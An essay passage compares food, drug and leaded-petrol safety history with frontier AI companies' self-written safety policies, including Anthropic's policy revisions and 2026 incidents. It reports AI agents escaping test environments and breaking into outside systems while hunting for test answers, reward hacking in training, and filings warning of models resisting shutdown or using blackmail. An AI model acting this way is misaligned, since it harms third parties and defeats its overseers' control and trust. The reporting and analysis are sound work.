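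Public inspectors did not do much better than AIB. Georgia's inspectors visited the factory for the FDA and missed the danger, partly because the company did not have to show them its test results. The FDA got the results only by invoking a law against bioterrorism. Georgia soon required food companies to report positive tests within 24 hours. In January 2011 President Obama signed the Food Safety Modernization Act, which required most food factories to write plans similar to HACCP and let the FDA order recalls.

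Problems with audits continued afterward. In July 2011, a private auditor gave Jensen Farms in Colorado 96 points out of 100, also a "superior" rating. That summer and autumn, the farm's melons caused an outbreak of Listeria, another bacterium, that killed 33 people.

### Melamine in the milk

In China in 2008, some milk dealers were watering down their milk, as Victorian dealers had, and adding melamine, an industrial chemical used to make plastics, to hide the dilution. The reader who defended humanity's record in 2023 said that food companies no longer knowingly and routinely put poison in food, but that was false in China in 2008.

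The trick worked because the standard test for protein actually measures nitrogen. Milk protein contains a fairly constant share of nitrogen, so laboratories multiply the nitrogen by 6.38 to estimate the protein. Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so each gram reads as:

0.667 × 6.38 ≈ 4.25 g of protein

Suppose a litre of good milk contains 30 g of protein, and a dealer mixes two parts milk with one part water. Each litre of the mixture has 20 g of protein, so the dealer needs to add 10 ÷ 4.25 ≈ 2.4 g of melamine per litre to make the test show 30 g again.

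Melamine can form kidney stones, and babies who drank nothing but formula got the largest doses. According to the Chinese government, about 294,000 children fell ill, more than 50,000 went to hospital and six may have died.

Sanlu, the company whose formula did the most harm, had received complaints since late 2007. Its tests confirmed melamine by the beginning of August 2008, but it kept selling formula it knew was contaminated. It told city officials, who did not tell Beijing for more than a month. Fonterra, the New Zealand dairy company that owned part of Sanlu, told its government, which told Beijing in early September. A public recall followed within days. Tests then found melamine in formula from 22 of 109 companies.

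Some of those companies may not have known what their suppliers were adding. Some dealers may not have known that melamine was poisonous, but they had little excuse for thinking it safe, because in 2007 melamine in Chinese ingredients had killed many American cats and dogs. The Chinese government had exempted Sanlu's products from routine inspection as a reward for good quality. After the scandal, it executed two people who had made or sold contaminated ingredients, gave Sanlu's chairwoman a life sentence and ended the exemptions.

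The claim is stronger in countries where inspectors look for this kind of fraud. The Peanut Corporation knowingly sold peanuts contaminated with Salmonella, though it did not add the Salmonella itself. Most food companies neither add contaminants nor knowingly sell contaminated food, but we cannot learn from scandals how often auditors miss or hide either practice.

### Auditors in Gujarat

A false audit usually becomes public only if something goes badly wrong. To find out how often ordinary audits are false, someone has to repeat the measurements independently. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such a check at 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where the law required polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year.

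Under the system's safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But factories chose and paid their own auditors. The average audit cost about 24,000 rupees ($480), while properly measuring the pollution at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

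The researchers left about half the factories under this system and put the rest, chosen at random, under a new one. The new system assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were closer to the engineers'.

Soot and dust from boilers show how bad the old system was. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories were over the legal limit, but the repeat measurements put 59 per cent over it. The false readings also clustered just under the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good:

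| Readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings across all the pollutants falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories where they did not depend on the owner, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

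Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for some of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far over the legal limit. As a result, the number of readings within the limit hardly changed.

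Food factories buy audits in the same way as the factories in the pollution study, and so do companies that need their accounts checked. In each case an auditor who reports bad news may lose the customer. The experiment shows that this conflict of interest can corrupt most of a market, even with rules against false reports, and that changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditors can largely correct it. Duflo and colleagues made all these changes at once, so they cannot say how much each change mattered, though reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began.

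Gujarat's small and medium-sized factories may be worse than large American food companies, which have more to lose from a scandal. Pollution is also easier to recheck. An engineer can repeat a reading ten days later with the same equipment, but a factory can clean up a Salmonella problem before a second visit. Repeating an audit of an AI developer would be harder still if its model had changed. The new system also needed a regulator that punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories at least once.

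### Grades in the window

Another approach is to show customers the inspection results and let them put pressure on the business. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving restaurants a hygiene grade of A, B or C to display in the window.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent and that an A raised a restaurant's revenue by about 5 per cent compared with a B. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records. Admissions for illnesses caused by food fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. The study became a popular example of how a simple label can change an industry, and nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after it appeared.

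Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reached the same 20 per cent with the original method, but found a different explanation when they looked at more years. Contaminated eggs had caused one of the largest Salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, mainly in southern California, and it was fading when the grades arrived. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades, but its Salmonella rate followed almost the same path:

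| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the 2003 method to the rest of southern California and found a similar "effect" of grades, although no county there had changed its policy.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, replied that illness in Los Angeles still fell compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significantly different from that in the rest of southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, doubted that grades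 in one county could have cut illness by a fifth across the whole region at once. The spillover explanation is hard to believe, because Orange County's rate fell about twice as much as Los Angeles's in 1998, and both rates had been falling since 1995.

Grades may still prevent some illness. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports a study linking New York's grades to fewer infections. But Ho and colleagues found that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so normal variation could hide even a large benefit. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. In California, the better-supported success may be that of the egg producers, who responded to the outbreak by testing for Salmonella, vaccinating hens and adopting HACCP. Like Jack in the Box, they acted after customers had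 become ill and sales were at risk.

### How many people food still makes ill

Food has become much less infectious over the long run. About 100 in every 100,000 Americans caught typhoid in 1900, often from water, milk or other food, and fewer than 2 in 1950. Clean water, sewers and pasteurised milk caused most of the decline, well before HACCP or restaurant grades.

Recent progress is harder to see. In 2011 the CDC estimated that food made 48 million Americans ill each year, about one in six, sent 128,000 to hospital and killed 3,000. Its 1999 estimate had been 76 million illnesses and 5,000 deaths, but the agency warned that the difference came largely from better methods. Most of the 48 million illnesses have no identified cause, and the 2011 study attributed 9.4 million to 31 known pathogens. In 2025 CDC researchers estimated that seven important pathogens had caused 9.9 million illnesses,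 53,300 hospital stays and 931 deaths in 2019. The methods differ again, but there is no sign of a large fall in illness in these figures.

Future trends will be harder to follow. The CDC tracks infections most closely through FoodNet, a network of ten state health departments that covers about 16 per cent of the population and actively collects results from laboratories. In July 2025 the CDC cut the pathogens that FoodNet must track from eight to two, Salmonella and the group of E. coli that includes O157:H7. States can keep counting the other six, which include Listeria and Campylobacter, and other national systems still receive reports, but those systems depend more on what doctors and laboratories send in.

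Two federal rules have also stalled. In April 2025 the Department of Agriculture withdrew a proposal that would have made it illegal to sell raw chicken with high levels of the most dangerous kinds of Salmonella. It had taken the same approach to E. coli in ground beef. From January 2026, companies handling foods such as leafy greens, soft cheese and peanut butter were supposed to keep records that would let the FDA trace a bad batch within a day. The FDA moved to delay this rule until July 2028, saying companies needed more time, and Congress told it not to enforce the rule before then.

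## Safety rules at the frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies mostly write their own safety rules, much as food companies decide for themselves that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe". In July 2023, several promised the US government to publish safety reports on their most powerful models, and most have since adopted longer policies of their own. In 2026, one of the leading companies weakened its policy, and several lost control of models they were testing.

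### How a safety policy works

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have adopted similar policies. The policies consist mainly of conditional promises. A company sets a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make a model dangerous. It tests how close new models are to the threshold and promises to have certain safeguards ready before a model crosses it.

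One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For a model near that threshold, Anthropic runs separate programs that screen what people ask and what the model answers. It controls which trusted users can skip the screening and pays outsiders to find ways around it. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because a thief could run a copy without any screening. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the first model to need these safeguards was Claude 4 Opus in May 2025, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons.

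As in approval regulation, testing comes before release, but the AI company itself sets the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy. Under such a system, Merrell could have approved its own application to sell thalidomide in 1960.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since the original. In October 2024 the company stopped fixing its tests in advance, because they went out of date, and allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it had to start meeting its new security standard, it stopped promising that the standard would protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the screening. That may be right, but loosening the standard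 so late does not inspire confidence.

Google failed to keep a simpler promise. In spring 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without the safety report it had pledged to publish (Fortune, 2025). It published a short report about three weeks later. The delay doesn't seem to have hurt anyone, but Google put the release ahead of a promise that was easy to keep.

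### The pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. If it couldn't build them in time, it would have to stop. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

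In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

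Anthropic's main argument was about competition. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. We can see what this argument requires with some invented numbers. Suppose that five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

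1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If one developer pauses, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent. For the pause to do no good, each of the other four would have to become about a quarter more dangerous because the fifth was no longer setting an example or sharing its research. The argument against pausing is stronger if the fifth developer was much safer than the rest. If its own risk was 0.2 per cent, the others would need to become only 5 per cent more dangerous to cancel out the benefit. But Anthropic had promised to pause only when it could not make its own models acceptably safe, and it could hardly assume then that it was safer than the others. The policy also says that the situation it warns about, in which one developer pauses and others don't, "has not yet arisen".

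Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The original exception was for an extreme emergency. From the second version on, it applied whenever a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

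In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to delay its most advanced models for safety if it had a clear lead over its rivals, or if all its serious rivals had strong protections and it did not.

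Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better to admit a promise was unrealistic than to keep it on paper and break it. They value the risk reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports. Chris Painter, who directs METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, also liked the reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. He feared that without a fixed line the company could justify one small step after another.

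Anthropic still judges most of its own progress. Outsiders must review a risk report only if Anthropic has withheld important information from it and the report covers a model that has crossed a very high threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it has helped to double the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to make a written case for safety once a model could do a junior researcher's job, a much lower threshold. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has also been able to ask for an outside review at any time.

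The policy changed what Anthropic did while compliance was manageable. The company says it built its protections against biological weapons at reasonable cost and applied them even when it was unsure that a model needed them. It then rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which compliance might have meant stopping, so nobody knows whether it would have followed the original policy.

### Who noticed the break-ins

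In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack without the restrictions it places on them for customers. Some of its agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) says the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
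|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own models are responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
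| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff caught the intruder largely with their own AI tools. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, they first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked requests to analyse the attack. They instead had to use a model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face less restricted access to its models.

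OpenAI disclosed the incident the day after it understood what had happened, but Tom's Hardware points out that this was ten days after the attack. The timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) suggests confusion rather than concealment. When Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was affected too. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that this had already been done. From this it realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

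The confusion was avoidable, because OpenAI had missed the warnings in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". People at Bradford had also noticed that something was wrong with the sweets, and sold them anyway.

OpenAI was unusually frank in its report. It disclosed that the agents had read 956 of the company's own stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm. It also disclosed that it had partly trained the behaviour into its models. Models earn rewards during training for completing tasks, and some agents had earned them by breaking the rules when their proper tools failed. One had copied the program it was supposed to recreate. China's milk buyers made a similar mistake in 2008, when they paid for any milk that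 passed the nitrogen test and suppliers added melamine to pass it.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that the incidents dated back to April and that two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic found the three incidents by searching more than 141,000 test runs (Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*), a rate of about one per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a company that checked 3,000 runs would have a 94 per cent chance of finding no incidents.

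Meta and Google have disclosed incidents too. The public learned about much of this because one company's security staff caught an intruder and reported it publicly. Regulators don't appear to have discovered any of these incidents, and the laws on reporting them have large gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that European law requires developers to report serious incidents only for models they have put on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal, and OpenAI never meant to release it. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, although a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

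American drug law had the same weakness before 1962, as the thalidomide case showed. The companies' own policies have also concentrated on release. Anthropic's policy dropped its references to hacking five months before the disclosures, although it had never treated hacking as a full category of catastrophic risk.

After July, OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity" and asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study what its agents had done. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants a law requiring companies to publish the full record of what engineers asked for and what the agents did. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that Anthropic temporarily halted some training, tightened security and reorganised the staff responsible.

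There is no sign yet that harm has fallen. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and an OpenAI agent in training got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The companies are now looking harder for incidents, so a rising count may partly reflect better detection, as it can with adverse drug reactions. The known damage so far is stolen credentials, copied data and a lot of repair work, which is minor compared with the harm from Vioxx.

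### What the pauses cost

Both companies have also slowed down for safety reasons. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. It also held back its new model, GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing to selected customers in early September. After the September incident it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

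There is little sign that these decisions reduced revenue. Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Its revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, which included the break-in disclosures and the training pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers that a weak quarter by Anthropic's standards, but he blames customers' dislike of some of its models and strong competition from OpenAI. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion a year, compared with reports of just over $40 billion in mid-August.

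The pauses may have slowed revenue growth, but a company that stops training can keep selling its existing models, and it loses customers only if a rival releases something better in the meantime. As far as the public accounts show, neither company withdrew a product that customers were already paying for, whereas Merck did so with Vioxx. The closest AI example is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it presumably expected to make money from, but customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra.

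OpenAI also postponed its share offering to deal with safety concerns, according to chief executive Sam Altman in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The postponement delays the money OpenAI would raise but doesn't reduce it, unless investors become less interested.

Anthropic took a bigger commercial risk over a different kind of rule, one about what customers may do with its models. It refused to let the Pentagon use them in certain offensive operations, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, says Anthropic now warns investors about official retaliation for its views, including selective enforcement, lost government contracts and visa decisions against its staff. The refusal shows that the company will keep some rules under pressure, but keeping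 this one didn't require it to fall behind in building its next model.

AI companies' customers have had less reason to leave than Jack in the Box's did, because the food poisoning harmed the restaurant's own customers, while the AI agents broke into other people's systems. Dario Amodei has argued that safety helps Anthropic sell, because businesses want models they can understand and control (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). That gives the company a reason to make Claude obey its customers, but much less reason to protect a stranger whose computers Claude enters during a test.

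Amodei went further in September 2026, when he called on the industry to "pace the frontier" and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Lina Khan wants AI companies to have supervisors like those at banks. The evaluators have a similar role but lack bank supervisors' legal powers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has told investors that it will accept the evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

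In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and asked for the freedom to criticise them in public and an anonymous way to raise concerns. In its current policy, Anthropic promises its staff both, at least on safety. These protections could matter a great deal, because Merck's memo and Purdue's marketing records came out only through lawsuits, years after people inside the companies had read them.

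### What Anthropic told investors

American companies must describe the risks to their business before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to these risks, compared with 38 pages in the filing by the rocket and AI company SpaceX, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). In its filing, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act too independently. Anthropic also says that its models may improve faster than the company can evaluate them and build safeguards.

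CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that models might resist being shut down or use blackmail to avoid it. Because Anthropic uses its models to build their successors, a flaw could also pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company cites the recent hacking incidents as an example of unintended behaviour. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company admits that deciding whether a model is safe to release is a matter of judgement, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate.

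Merck told its sales staff not to discuss a trial, whereas Anthropic's filing openly discloses the general danger. But a company has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of, because shareholders will find it harder to sue over something it warned them about. The filing also describes disasters mainly as threats to Anthropic's business. Doctors can use a drug label to identify patients who should avoid the drug, but people can't protect themselves from an AI catastrophe by not buying the shares. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that safety might not keep up.

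Investors were happy to pay. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range it had announced. It sold about 956 million of them itself, which brings in:

956,351,354 × $83 ≈ $79.4 billion

Anthropic could survive a pause of many months with this and the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments it held in June. But it has promised to spend more than $70 billion on computing over the next year and several hundred billion dollars after that. It must pay much of that even if its models sell poorly, so a long pause that lost it customers would quickly become expensive.

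Anthropic's new shareholders can't easily force it to abandon a safety rule, because the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the directors, but the founders and employees can together overrule it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to take over improving AI. If the founders believe that, their control protects the company from impatient investors but doesn't remove the pressure to race.

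### The accord, the auditors and the subpoenas

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the voluntary accord that Khan objected to. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Google's missing safety report shows that a company may face few consequences for breaking a promise to the White House.

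The value of the auditors will depend on who chooses, pays and checks them, as the Gujarat experiment showed. Anthropic's rules for choosing who reviews its risk reports are better than most food companies' rules for choosing auditors. A reviewer can't have a financial stake in Anthropic or depend entirely on AI companies for its income, and the trust must approve the choice. Reviewers see nearly everything and publish their findings. But Anthropic wrote these rules and can change them.

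States can require audits, and Illinois has passed an audit law for AI developers. California has passed laws on the auditors. Congress or the courts could override these laws, as they could the states' food laws. An audit checks whether a company follows its own safety policy, so it can achieve little if the policy is weak. Peanut factories had to keep Salmonella out of the food, but AI developers have no comparable standard for how often a model may escape from a test.

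Investigators can demand documents that auditors never see. After the attack on Hugging Face, fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its records, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August. On 30 September, the day after the accord, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. These inquiries could show whether the companies knew more than they have disclosed, which matters because almost all of the public account of the July attack comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face or researchers OpenAI invited in.

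Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that the industry set up a body to regulate itself. This would address Anthropic's complaint that no company can realistically pause alone, because the rules would also bind its rivals. The body would also have more expertise than most governments. But the flavour industry's own panel can judge ingredients safe without the FDA's agreement, which shows the danger of self-regulation. An AI industry regulator would need the power to stop a member from training or releasing a model, and the companies it would restrain would have to grant it that power.

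## What the cases share, and industries with a worse record

The AI companies' accidents are too recent for anyone to know whether the fixes have worked. The food and drug cases are older, so we can measure how long each harm went on after the first serious warning. The table also includes leaded petrol, which has a much worse record.

| Case | Type of harm | Years from first evidence to effective action | Who had the evidence | What forced the change | Did harm fall? |
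|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victorian adulteration | Mostly fraud, some poisoning | About 50 (1820–1872) | Chemists, who published it | Shop tests, deaths, then inspectors | Fraud did; illness is unclear |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Quick, obvious deaths | Under 1 (1937–38) | Nobody had tested it | Over 100 deaths | Yes |
| Cutter vaccine | Quick, obvious paralysis | Weeks (1955) | Doctors and health officials | Paralysed children | Yes |
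| Thalidomide | Nerve damage, birth defects | 1 to 2 (1961–62) | Doctors abroad, partly the companies | Injured children | Yes |
| Trans fat (US) | Slow, hidden among other heart attacks | 16 to labels, 25 to a ban (1990–2015) | Scientists, who published it | Petitions and a lawsuit | Probably |
| E. coli in ground beef | Quick, traceable illness | About 9 (1993–2002) | Health departments | Children's deaths, a huge recall | Yes, by more than half |
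| OxyContin | Addiction and overdose | No single step worked | Purdue | Prosecutions and lawsuits | Not for decades |
| Vioxx | Hidden among other heart attacks | 4 (2000–04) | Merck and the FDA, before most doctors | Merck's placebo trial | Yes |
| Melamine in milk | Kidney stones within months | Under 1 (2007–08) | Sanlu | Its foreign part-owner spoke up | Yes |
| Leaded petrol (US) | Slow, slight damage to almost everyone | About 50 (1922–75) | Mostly the companies' own laboratory | Catalytic converters, outside scientists | Yes |

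The delays depend on where we start counting. The 25-year delay for trans fat starts with the Dutch trial in 1990, but Fred Kummerow had found the fat in dead people's tissues in 1957, and counting from then gives 58 years. We also pick the starting points with hindsight. In 1957 it was hard to tell Kummerow's warning from others that later proved unfounded.

### Four patterns and some exceptions

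Laws usually follow deaths. A drug bill had been stuck in Congress for four years when deaths from Massengill's elixir prompted Congress to pass it. But no single disaster led to the American additives law of 1958, and New York City banned trans fat based on blood tests and statistics. Deaths don't always lead to a law either. Leaded petrol killed a group of factory workers in 1924, and although newspapers covered the deaths, it stayed on sale for another 70 years.

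Quick, visible harms get fixed sooner than slow, scattered ones. Doctors needed about two weeks to spot Cutter's live vaccine, while trans fat stayed in food for decades and killed far more people. OxyContin is an exception, because seeing a harm does little good when people disagree about its cause. Overdoses are sudden and recorded, yet the deaths continued for years after Purdue's first guilty plea. It was easy to blame an overdose on the person who took the pills, and Richard Sackler, then Purdue's president, urged his staff to do so in 2001.

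Safety also tends to improve when someone independent can see the evidence and stop the sale. Frances Kelsey could do both with thalidomide. Hassall could only publish his findings, and most of the coffee sellers he exposed responded by changing the label. Even with the evidence on trans fat and the power to act, the FDA took 25 years to do so. It also matters who gains from delay, which kept thalidomide off the American market but let companies keep selling trans fat.

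Gains can erode when attention or funding lapses. The cuts to the CDC's tracking of foodborne infections and the withdrawn proposal on Salmonella in chicken may turn out to be examples, though nobody has shown that either has made more people ill. Some gains take less work to maintain. A biscuit factory that has changed its oil and recipe has little reason to change back, whereas a restaurant has to cook every hamburger properly every day.

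### When profit protects safety

Profit gave companies a reason to keep products safe when customers could trace harm to a product and the company needed them to come back. Jack in the Box is the clearest example. Lawsuits can have the same effect, and so can a regulator whose trust is worth money to the company. Merck had all of these reasons to be careful, but it spent four years explaining away the first bad result before it withdrew Vioxx.

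Profit worked against safety when the harm came late, when only the company had the evidence, or when the costs fell on people who were not its customers. Delay can be enough by itself. Suppose that a company saves $10 million a year by leaving out a safeguard, and that the harm will eventually cost it $200 million in lawsuits and lost sales. If the harm comes to light after a year, leaving out the safeguard was a terrible decision. If it takes 20 years, and the company discounts future money at 8 per cent a year, the sums in today's money are:

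Savings: 10 × (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.08 ≈ $98 million

Cost of the harm: 200 ÷ 1.08²⁰ ≈ $43 million

The company is now $55 million better off without the safeguard. If there is only a one in four chance that anybody will trace the harm to the company, the expected cost falls to about $11 million. The executives who made the decision will probably have retired by then.

Not every company calculates this way, and some calculate badly. The Peanut Corporation had regular customers and a product that made people ill within days, so by this reasoning it should have been careful. Its president shipped contaminated peanuts anyway, which destroyed the company. He may have thought nobody would trace them because they went into hundreds of other firms' products.

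### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, a General Motors engine "knocked" because its fuel ignited too early. In December 1921, the company's researchers found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon of petrol stopped the knocking for about a cent a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who led the work, expected to win a fifth of the petrol market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005).

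Lead was already a well-known poison, and scientists warned about the additive before it went on sale. In 1922 a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked GM whether it had considered public health. Midgley wrote back that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", but he was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, recounts the exchange. Herbert Needleman was not a neutral historian, because the lead industry had spent years attacking his research on children, but Kovarik quotes the same letter.

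The fuel went on sale in February 1923. GM and its partners, Standard Oil and the chemical company DuPont, called it "Ethyl" and kept the word "lead" out of the advertising. In October 1924, workers making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began hallucinating and became violent, and five died within about a week. Needleman and Gee count at least 11 deaths at three plants, and Kovarik at least 19. Midgley blamed the workers for ignoring instructions, and he poured the additive over his hands to reassure reporters. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales.

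GM had paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals, under a contract that let the Ethyl company approve the report before publication. The Bureau announced that the danger to the public seemed remote. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, objected that the Bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated, so the dust had not built up as it would in a street.

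At a conference the Surgeon General called in May 1925, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. The companies replied that progress depended on the additive and that they had no substitute, although blending alcohol into petrol also stopped the knocking. About two dozen other countries used such blends, and in 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on one to promote it. Price was a fair objection, but estimates differed. Midgley thought alcohol made from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company put the price of alcohol at 10 to 20 cents.

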